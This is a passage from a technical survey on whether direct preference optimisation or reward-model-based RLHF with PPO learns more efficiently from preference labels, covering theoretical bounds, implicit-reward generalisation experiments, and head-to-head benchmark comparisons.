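$$n \approx \frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

fresh comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The seventh power is 78,000 at a range of 5 and 10 million at a range of 10. That is far below the exponential factors for χPO but still much too large to guide a labelling budget.

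The theorem also requires that the true reward is in the class, that the best policy is not too far from the reference policy, and that $\beta$ shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Its main version assumes that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities are a nonlinear function of the reward, so a reward with few features may need a much larger $d$, and some of the difficulty could reappear in $d$. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other preference classes using a more general measure of complexity.

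SE-POPO removes the exponential factor by collecting fresh labels against a better opponent, not by skipping a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues first write the objective in terms of a reward function and then substitute the policy's implicit reward, as in the derivation of DPO. Their argument would work equally well for a learner that refitted an explicit reward model to the same pairs and solved the policy stage exactly.

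In their experiments, an existing reward model supplied the labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with a simplified bonus that avoids extra sampling.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% |

The order agrees with the theory, but the differences on held-out prompts are tiny, and those on AlpacaEval 2 are about as large as the variation between random seeds that Xie and colleagues warn of. A separate test kept the DPO loss and changed only which policy supplied the second response. After three rounds, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model, and drawing one from the reference policy gave 89.4%. The published average reward for that round is higher with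 the reference policy, which contradicts the paper's discussion, so two entries may have been swapped. None of these experiments varies the reward range, so they don't test whether the number of comparisons needed stops growing exponentially with it.

### Fixed datasets

With a fixed dataset, the learner can't choose a better opponent. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and say that all earlier work has it. SE-POPO is a counterexample to the first claim in online learning, but the claim is correct for some fixed datasets. Suppose labelers compare the responses with rewards of 10 and 9 only with the bad one. In 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the bad response wins on average 0.5 and 1.2 times, respectively. Neither a reward model nor a direct method can reliably identify the better response from such counts without shared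 features or other comparisons.

However, the number of pairs needed depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Suppose the reference policy gives each good response 10% of the time, and the developer draws both responses in every pair from it. About 2% of pairs then compare the two good responses, so 1,000 pairs contain the 20 comparisons needed to estimate their difference with a standard error of 0.5. If the reference policy gives each good response only 1% of the time, the same precision takes 100,000 pairs. These numbers depend on how often the good responses appear together, and would be the same if the bad response had a reward of −100. The exponential factor in χPO's bound may therefore be avoidable when both responses come from a policy that covers the good ones, although this example doesn't prove it for large model classes.

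## How well a policy's implicit reward judges new responses

The worst-case bounds in the earlier sections are too loose to predict how many comparisons a neural network needs. Researchers can get a better idea by training two copies of the same language model on the same comparisons, one as a reward model and the other with DPO. They then count how often each model scores the preferred response higher in unseen pairs. The DPO model's score is its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

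The test stops before the policy stage of two-stage RLHF, so it involves no on-policy sampling, fresh labels or PPO. The two models therefore differ only in how they turn a response into a score. If the reward model ranks new pairs more accurately, it has learned more about people's preferences from the same labels. The test doesn't show whether the policy stage can use that knowledge.

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, their initial results suggested that DPO policies generalise about as well as policies trained with PPO, but they called for a fuller study. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that implicit rewards rank new responses less accurately than reward models do, especially when the responses differ from the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) repeats this finding as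 a general weakness of DPO, but later experiments show that the weakness depends on how the new responses differ from the training data.

### Varying the number of comparisons

Shi and colleagues ran the test at several dataset sizes, so their results are direct evidence on sample efficiency. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that separately labels the better and the safer response in each pair. Using three random seeds, they report that the reward model gains an advantage over the policy's implicit reward as the number of comparisons falls.

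This suggests that the implicit reward can learn the same preferences but needs more comparisons to do so, since a policy that could not represent them would stay behind the reward model however many comparisons it had. But GPT-2 Large is a small model, and Anthropic's dataset has many times more than 9,000 comparisons, so the reward model's advantage may not last with larger models and more data.

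### Recognising a correct answer without producing one

It is odd that there is a gap at all, because the two models are nearly identical. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out to explain it. A reward model reads the prompt and response, computes a list of numbers $h(x,y)$ called the hidden representation, and takes a weighted sum:

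$$r(x,y) = u^\top h(x,y).$$

The DPO model has the same network underneath, but its score adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank responses perfectly without being likely to write good ones. This challenges a common explanation, that DPO has a harder task because a policy must write good answers, while a reward model only has to recognise them. They start from any reference policy, multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale. The implicit reward then ranks every correct response above every incorrect one by exactly $\delta$, but the chance of producing a correct response has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 100, a chance of one in a trillion rises to no more than one in ten billion.

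One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether a policy's implicit reward can judge answers that the policy can't produce. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph, or network of points, that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Pythia models with a billion parameters were trained on 1,000 graphs of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the reward model 98.0%. When asked to write a route, the DPO models produced no valid ones, even for the training graphs.

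The theorem is less reassuring than the experiment. If an implicit reward separates all correct responses from all incorrect ones by at least $\delta$, the odds of producing a correct response must rise by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ over the starting model's odds. The experiment used $\beta = 0.01$, so a margin of 1 would mean a factor of $e^{100}$, enough to make even a policy that guessed routes at random almost always right. Perhaps the starting model was far worse than random guessing because the answer format was new to it, or perhaps the implicit reward was also high for incorrect text unlike anything in the test pairs, which contain only orderings of the ten points.

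A policy's need to write answers doesn't explain why its implicit reward ranks them less accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that this need may still help explain differences between the finished policies, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues.

### Wording and meaning

Their own explanation is that an implicit reward depends more on the exact words of a response. To show why, they freeze the network and train only its last layer. For a reward model, this layer is the vector $u$, and one training step on a comparison changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

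$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = c\; h(\bar x,\bar y)^\top\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big), \qquad c>0.$$

Only the representations appear in this formula. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so a label for one response also shifts the reward of a paraphrase in the right direction.

A policy's last layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose each response is a single token. A DPO step adds a multiple of $h(x)$ to the preferred token's row, subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's row, and leaves the other rows unchanged. If two tokens never appear in the training responses, the odds between them never change, so their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens is exactly 50% however long training lasts.

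The reward model can do better on the same tokens. With enough training, it correctly ranks every new pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly, where $u^*$ is the vector that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin. This theorem assumes that both models can fit the training comparisons perfectly.

The reward model has fewer parameters to learn than the policy, which helps to explain the result. If the representation has 2,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the reward model learns 2,000 parameters and the policy learns 200 million. Nika and colleagues' bounds also favour the reward model when the reward has fewer dimensions than the policy.

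This setting is extreme, however, because real responses share most of their vocabulary with the training data, and training usually changes the representations. Razin and colleagues also cite Im and Li's *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025), which proves under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the possible responses stay the same.

With longer responses, an implicit reward can even move in the wrong direction. Let $b$ be a token in the preferred response and $a$ a token in a new response, and let $p$ and $q$ be the policy's next-token probabilities at those two places. When the representations at the two places are similar, the effect of $b$ on the reward of the new response is proportional to

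$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

Suppose "yes" and "sure" each have probability 0.5 at both places, and the preferred response has "yes". Then $\rho$ is 0.5 if the new response also has "yes", −0.5 if it has "sure", and zero if it has a word that the policy would never use there. Training therefore lowers the reward of the synonym but doesn't change that of the unrelated word, because any probability "yes" gains comes from "sure". Tokens in the rejected response have the opposite effect.

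Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with reward models on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained four small language models on 80 prompts, updating all the weights, with the agreeing response always marked as preferred. With the original wording, the reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked every pair correctly, including on 40 new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the reward models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

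Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 2% means the implicit rewards consistently ranked the paraphrases backwards. The wording may have made this worse, because the agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response would be" and half of the disagreeing responses in training also begin with "My". Other paraphrases might have scored closer to 50%, but the first word should not affect a reward based on meaning.

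### Chat, mathematics and code

Razin and colleagues then used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, the general chat dataset, and another on 1,000 comparisons of solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy over the six models and three random seeds.

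| Test pairs | Trained on chat: reward model | Trained on chat: implicit reward | Trained on maths: reward model | Trained on maths: implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
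| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The first row is the most relevant to sample efficiency. After training on the same 2,000 comparisons, the reward model was about 10 points more accurate than the policy's implicit reward on new pairs from the same dataset. It was more accurate in all 18 matched runs. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to wording as well, because new responses from the same dataset express similar content in different words.

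On code, however, the implicit reward was more accurate than the reward model, by 8 points after training on chat and by 14 after training on mathematics. It also did much better on RewardBench's mathematics pairs after training on chat. But after training on other mathematics data, its accuracy on those pairs was close to chance, while the reward model's was almost perfect. The survey's general verdict against implicit rewards is too broad, because they sometimes do better on a new subject. Razin and colleagues don't explain why.

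The reward model's 98.8% also calls for caution. These are fairly small models trained on 1,000 comparisons, and they may have learned a consistent difference in style between correct and incorrect solutions rather than how to check the working.

Each test set has only 200 pairs, so the sampling error for a single model is about 3 points. The difference on French responses could be partly chance, but differences of 10 points or more are harder to explain that way. After five passes through the data, both kinds of model ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly. Huang and colleagues found that DPO's policies get worse with repeated passes, so a test after one pass might show a smaller gap. Razin and colleagues tried other learning rates and values of $\beta$ with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the pattern stayed the same.

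They also used this model to test two other possible causes of the gap. An implicit reward depends on representations at every token, while a reward model normally uses only the final one, so they trained a reward model on the average representation across all tokens. They also trained an implicit reward without the reference policy. Neither change removed the gap.

Results from a third kind of reward model give some support to the wording explanation. This model scores a response by the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. The score is still a token probability, but always of the same token. Its accuracy on new UltraFeedback pairs was 71.4%, between that of the implicit reward and that of the standard reward model, and it was more robust to paraphrasing than the implicit reward.

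Shi and colleagues cite what appear to be the same accuracies, but attribute them to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). If the accuracies are the same, they are not a second set of results.

Direct methods may not have to rank responses badly. Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO ranked held-out pairs better than DPO, though they did not compare it with an explicit reward model.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

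Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, but the policy stage also uses the size of the difference. In the example of the student's email, tripling all the true rewards keeps every pair in the right order. But at $\beta = 0.5$, the policy stage would give C, the apology with a new date, 89% of the time instead of 25%. The penalised gap would be 0.47, compared with 0.19 for the untrained reference policy. Dividing the rewards by ten also preserves the order, but C's probability would hardly rise above its initial 4%.

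Noisy labels also limit accuracy. If the three pairs in that example are equally common, even the true reward matches only 71% of the labels. An accuracy of 75% on a real dataset could therefore be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on how consistent the labels are.

A policy can also write good answers while its implicit reward ranks paraphrases badly. Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope", and the first two are correct. After training, the probabilities are 97% for "yes", 0.5% for "sure", 0.5% for "no" and 2% for "nope". The implicit reward now ranks "nope" above "sure", but the policy answers correctly 97.5% of the time. A policy needs only one good way to phrase an answer, so DPO's policies may be harmed less than the paraphrase results suggest. Razin and colleagues suggest that dependence on wording may contribute to DPO's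 weaker performance, but their experiments measure only how well the implicit reward ranks responses.

High ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee good responses either. The Hamiltonian-cycle models never wrote a valid route. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on fixed responses ranked responses more accurately than policies trained on-policy, but the responses they wrote were worse.

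For two-stage RLHF, it also matters how much the scores vary among the policy's own responses. Leaving out the penalty, the policy stage follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. If the sampled responses all get nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero and the policy learns slowly, even if the scores are in the right order. Razin and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for a proof that low variance slows training in this way.

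They report that reward models score the two responses in a pair further apart than implicit rewards do. After training on chat, the average difference on new UltraFeedback pairs was 1.01 standard deviations of the score for the reward model and 0.81 for the implicit reward. But the reward model's differences were also larger on code, where it ranked fewer pairs correctly, and a large difference in the wrong direction would train a policy to prefer the worse response. DPO doesn't train its own policy on these scores, so a small difference matters only if a developer uses the implicit reward to train another policy.

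## Which method gives better language models in head-to-head tests

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the responses that a policy writes, so developers choosing between the two methods also need tests that train a policy each way and compare the responses. Of the three best-known tests, from 2023 and 2024, DPO won the first and two-stage RLHF with PPO won the next two, by margins that depend heavily on the task.

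### The first tests

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the first, a GPT-2 Large policy was trained to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preference pairs without noise. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward.

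PPO lost to DPO here even when it was given the true reward. This version of PPO used no comparisons, so a shortage of them can't explain the loss. At a given KL divergence, no policy can earn more than the exact optimum for the true reward, so PPO can't have come close to that optimum and still lost.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using comparisons that people had made between summaries from a similar model. Both policies started from the same GPT-J model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time across 272 responses, with a standard error of about 3 points. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt also asked which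 summary was more concise, but only 47% when it didn't.

PPO had an advantage in this test because it also trained on unlabeled Reddit posts and because Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. DPO also did better than PPO on news articles, which neither policy had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

The third task, dialogue, was not a real test of PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues used a published PPO model instead of training their own. They found no prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used best of 128 as a substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. Best of 128 uses a reward model trained on the same comparisons as DPO, so the result suggests that the reward model captured little that DPO missed.

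### PPO with better settings

DPO led academic benchmarks in 2024, but the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this difference. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset. The table shows each model's average score from a reward model used only for evaluation, and the results of GPT-4's comparisons with the starting model on 100 prompts.

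| Method | Average score | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 33 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 29 | 13 |

GPT-4 rated PPO's response better than DPO's on 42 prompts and DPO's better on 30. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur nearly one time in five. Human judges also favored PPO, preferring it 45% of the time and DPO 29%. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 38% to 33%. When a learned reward model supplied its labels, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap in average score between DPO and PPO.

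Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more than DPO. For DPO, they searched over the batch size. For PPO, they studied three settings in detail and kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation data. This extra work doesn't explain PPO's lead in dialogue, because PPO already scored 0.706 before they added the three settings. Changing DPO's $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference, but they did not try 0.01, which a later study found best for DPO.

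Xu and colleagues' results on the SafeRLHF dataset are harder to interpret. They trained the model to prefer the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They then removed some of the pairs to see how this affected each method. The table shows helpfulness relative to the dataset's official model.

| Training pairs | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe responses |
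|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

PPO does better in the first two rows, but DPO does better in the third. The paper's headline comparison uses PPO's result from the first row and DPO's from the last, so the two methods had different training pairs. They also had different starting models, because DPO's had extra training on safe responses. PPO reached a helpfulness of 4.47 with 99.6% safe responses when it started from that same model and used all the pairs, so its advantage on the full dataset is real.

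The last row shows a risk of optimising a reward model. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs of safe responses, the remaining labels were all about safety. The reward model therefore learned only about safety, and the PPO policy often refused to answer.

### Equal numbers of comparisons

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more carefully in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, a model based on Llama 2, for both the policy and the reward model. Both methods learned from the same comparisons, at most 60,908 per dataset, and PPO sampled its responses to the prompts from those comparisons. They searched over settings for both methods in pilot experiments, then averaged scores on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

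| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dataset | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The starting model scored 56.8. PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, but its average lead was only 0.7 points, which Ivison and colleagues report as statistically significant. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, and models trained with it more often worked through problems step by step, but it trailed by 2.5 points in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where safety scores fell from 91.8 at the start to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point.

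The choice of preference dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. DPO scored about the same with 9,270 comparisons from HelpSteer (58.0) as with 158,530 from Anthropic's dataset (58.1). HelpSteer's annotators rated each response on several qualities, and Ivison and colleagues found that datasets with such ratings tended to be better than those with a single overall judgement.

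They also tested whether a better reward model would increase PPO's lead.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Accuracy on RewardBench | PPO policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 60,908 | 61.0% | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters | 259,851 | 79.8% | 61.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | 60,908 | 73.6% | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters | 259,851 | 73.9% | 61.8 |

The smaller reward model became 19 points more accurate when trained on the larger mixture of datasets, but the policy trained on its scores got slightly worse. The 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on UltraFeedback alone, raised the policy's average score by 0.6 points, mostly through better results on school mathematics problems. This gain doesn't show that the reward model learned more efficiently from its labels, because the larger network began with more knowledge than the 13-billion-parameter policy.

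PPO can also train on unlabeled prompts. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from the GSM8K mathematics benchmark with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the benchmark's test problems rose from 46% to 62%. A more general mixture of mathematics and coding prompts did not improve the overall average. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO, using a reward model of the same size, scored 64.9. These scores come from the paper's table, although one sentence in the text puts DPO ahead.

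### Tests with checkable answers

PPO's largest wins are in programming, where a computer can check the answers. Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 10 if a program passed all of a problem's tests and 0 if it failed any. For iterative DPO on the APPS benchmark, they sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and used the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. If all five failed, they took a correct solution from the dataset. On CodeContest, they built DPO's pairs from the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs.

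The table gives results for CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters. The APPS figures are the share of problems solved in five attempts. For CodeContest, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
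| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

DPO made the model worse, and on CodeContest the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code after one pass through the data. One possible cause is that correct programs always rank above incorrect ones, which lets DPO's margins grow without limit.

PPO got the true reward from the tests instead of learning a reward model, so this result doesn't show that a reward model needs fewer comparisons. PPO also got many more labels, because it made 16 passes over the problems and the tests scored the new programs it wrote in each pass, while DPO made only one pass. Xu and colleagues describe the feedback from the tests as nearly perfect for both methods, so DPO's poor results here must come from the training method or the choice of programs, not from errors in the labels.

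The PPO settings mattered more than the choice of method. With a batch of 64 responses and none of the three added techniques, the PPO-trained model solved only 18.0% of introductory problems, much less than with iterative DPO and less than half the starting model's share. Normalising the estimates of how much better each response was than expected raised this to 38.1%. A larger batch then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. Model size also mattered. With 7 billion parameters, the model solved 29.4% of introductory problems after PPO training, slightly less than the 30.0% it solved before.

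DPO also depended more than PPO on the starting model. When both started from a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on correct solutions, DPO solved 12.8% of APPS problems on average and PPO solved 15.1%. When they started from the original pretrained model, DPO solved 0.24% and PPO solved 13.8%.

Many of the benchmarks in Ivison and colleagues' study also have checkable answers, but the study used those answers only to score the finished models. Training used preference comparisons, so the study still tests how well each method learns from preferences.

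### What else differed between the methods

In each of these comparisons, PPO had other advantages or disadvantages besides the reward model.

| Comparison | Learned reward model | On-policy responses | Extra labels or prompts | Compute | Search over settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | PPO only | PPO only | unlabelled posts for PPO | more for PPO | little for DPO |
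| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | PPO only | PPO only | none | more for PPO | wider for PPO |
| Xu and colleagues, APPS | neither | PPO throughout, iterative DPO at the start | test results for PPO's new programs | more for PPO | wider for PPO |
| Ivison and colleagues, main comparison | PPO only | PPO only | none | more for PPO | both methods |

Ivison and colleagues write that PPO takes considerably more compute than DPO, but they did not measure the difference. None of these comparisons therefore shows which method would produce the better model with equal compute. If DPO uses less, a developer could use the remainder to train a larger policy or to sample and rank new pairs.

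Even Ivison and colleagues' comparison changes the reward model and the source of the responses at the same time. Other research suggests that the source accounts for much of the difference. *Humanline* (2025) summarises earlier findings that PPO performs about as well as DPO when both train on fixed responses, and that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with standard PPO. Xu and colleagues' results for iterative DPO in dialogue fit this pattern.

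A more recent design separates the two effects by varying the source of the responses without changing the loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) trains a model with the DPO loss on responses generated by a second copy of the model. Every $s$ steps, the copy receives the latest parameters from the model in training. With $s = 1$, the responses are fully on-policy, and larger values make them more out of date. If the copy never changes, the result is ordinary offline DPO.

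The same paper includes GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that also trains on responses from the current policy. If online DPO at $s = 1$ and GRPO use the same scorer, any difference in their results comes from the training algorithm. That difference doesn't measure how many human comparisons the scorer needed, since both methods depend on it equally.

### How many comparisons PPO's lead is worth

To measure sample efficiency, a study has to show how quality changes with the number of comparisons. Rafailov et al., Xu et al. and Ivison et al. designed their main tests to compare final quality instead. But Ivison et al. trained DPO on both the full and a reduced version of three datasets, which allows a rough estimate of its sample efficiency.

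| Dataset | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, full dataset | Pairs in full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 500,000 |
| Anthropic's dataset | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 158,530 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 180,099 |

On all three datasets, DPO with the full set of comparisons did better than PPO with the reduced set. If DPO's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, DPO would need about three times as many comparisons to match PPO on StackExchange, and about one and a half times as many on the other two datasets.

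These ratios are uncertain because the score differences are small. Raising PPO's score on Anthropic's dataset by 0.2 points would change the ratio from about 1.4 to 2.6. Only Anthropic's labels come from people asked to compare responses; StackExchange uses votes on public answers, and Nectar is synthetic. The estimate also combines the effects of the reward model and the on-policy responses. Still, it suggests that PPO's advantage on ordinary preference data is equivalent to having a modest multiple of the labels, far less than the differences in some worst-case theory.

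Xu and colleagues also trained on a smaller part of Anthropic's dataset, containing only comparisons about helpfulness. PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. The starting model scored 0.532, so PPO kept 38% of its improvement and DPO about 14%. This could mean that PPO is less affected by having fewer labels, but the smaller set also leaves out the comparisons about harmlessness, so the labels differ in content as well as number.

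*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tests an algorithm that updates a reward model and a policy as each new preference label arrives. The algorithm also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses this estimate to choose informative comparisons. With Gemma models, it matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000.

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, so that a million labels with their algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF. This prediction goes far beyond their data. They assume that 50 times as many labels with their algorithm would have the same effect as 5,000 times as many with offline RLHF.

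The tenfold saving is much larger than the advantage of PPO over DPO estimated above, but it is relative to offline RLHF, not a direct method. It therefore supports collecting fresh labels on well-chosen pairs, but doesn't show that using a separate reward model is better than going without one. A direct method that could estimate its own uncertainty might choose equally useful pairs.

Of these four studies, only Asghari and colleagues' was designed to measure sample efficiency, and none compares full learning curves for a direct method and two-stage RLHF. Shi and colleagues come closest with their test on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, but it measures how well the models rank responses rather than how well they write them.

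### What developers use now

Several recent open models still use DPO, usually as one stage in a longer process. Lambert, who co-wrote the study by Ivison and colleagues, describes four examples in his lecture.

| Model | Date | How its developers used DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | on reasoning traces, after supervised training |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | on reasoning traces, after supervised training |
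| LFM2 | November 2025 | on semi-online data, before reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | combined with a second offline loss, on data scored by a reward model |

These recipes often combine DPO with parts of the approach it was supposed to replace. Nemotron 3's developers scored the training data with a reward model, and LFM2's developers used partly updated responses. DPO's popularity in open models is therefore weak evidence that developers can do without reward models or on-policy responses.

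Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods that can produce better ones. He also thinks the base model and the data matter far more than the algorithm, consistent with the wide range of scores Ivison and colleagues found across datasets. He expects DPO to help most in recipes that mix training data from many other models, and less in simpler recipes.

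The cost of labels has also changed because, according to Lambert, most modern DPO training uses preferences labelled by a strong model instead of people. In delta learning, the approach behind Olmo 3, developers take the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, such as Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Nobody has to judge the pair, so developers can make as many comparisons as their compute allows. Sample efficiency then matters much less than when a person must judge each comparison.
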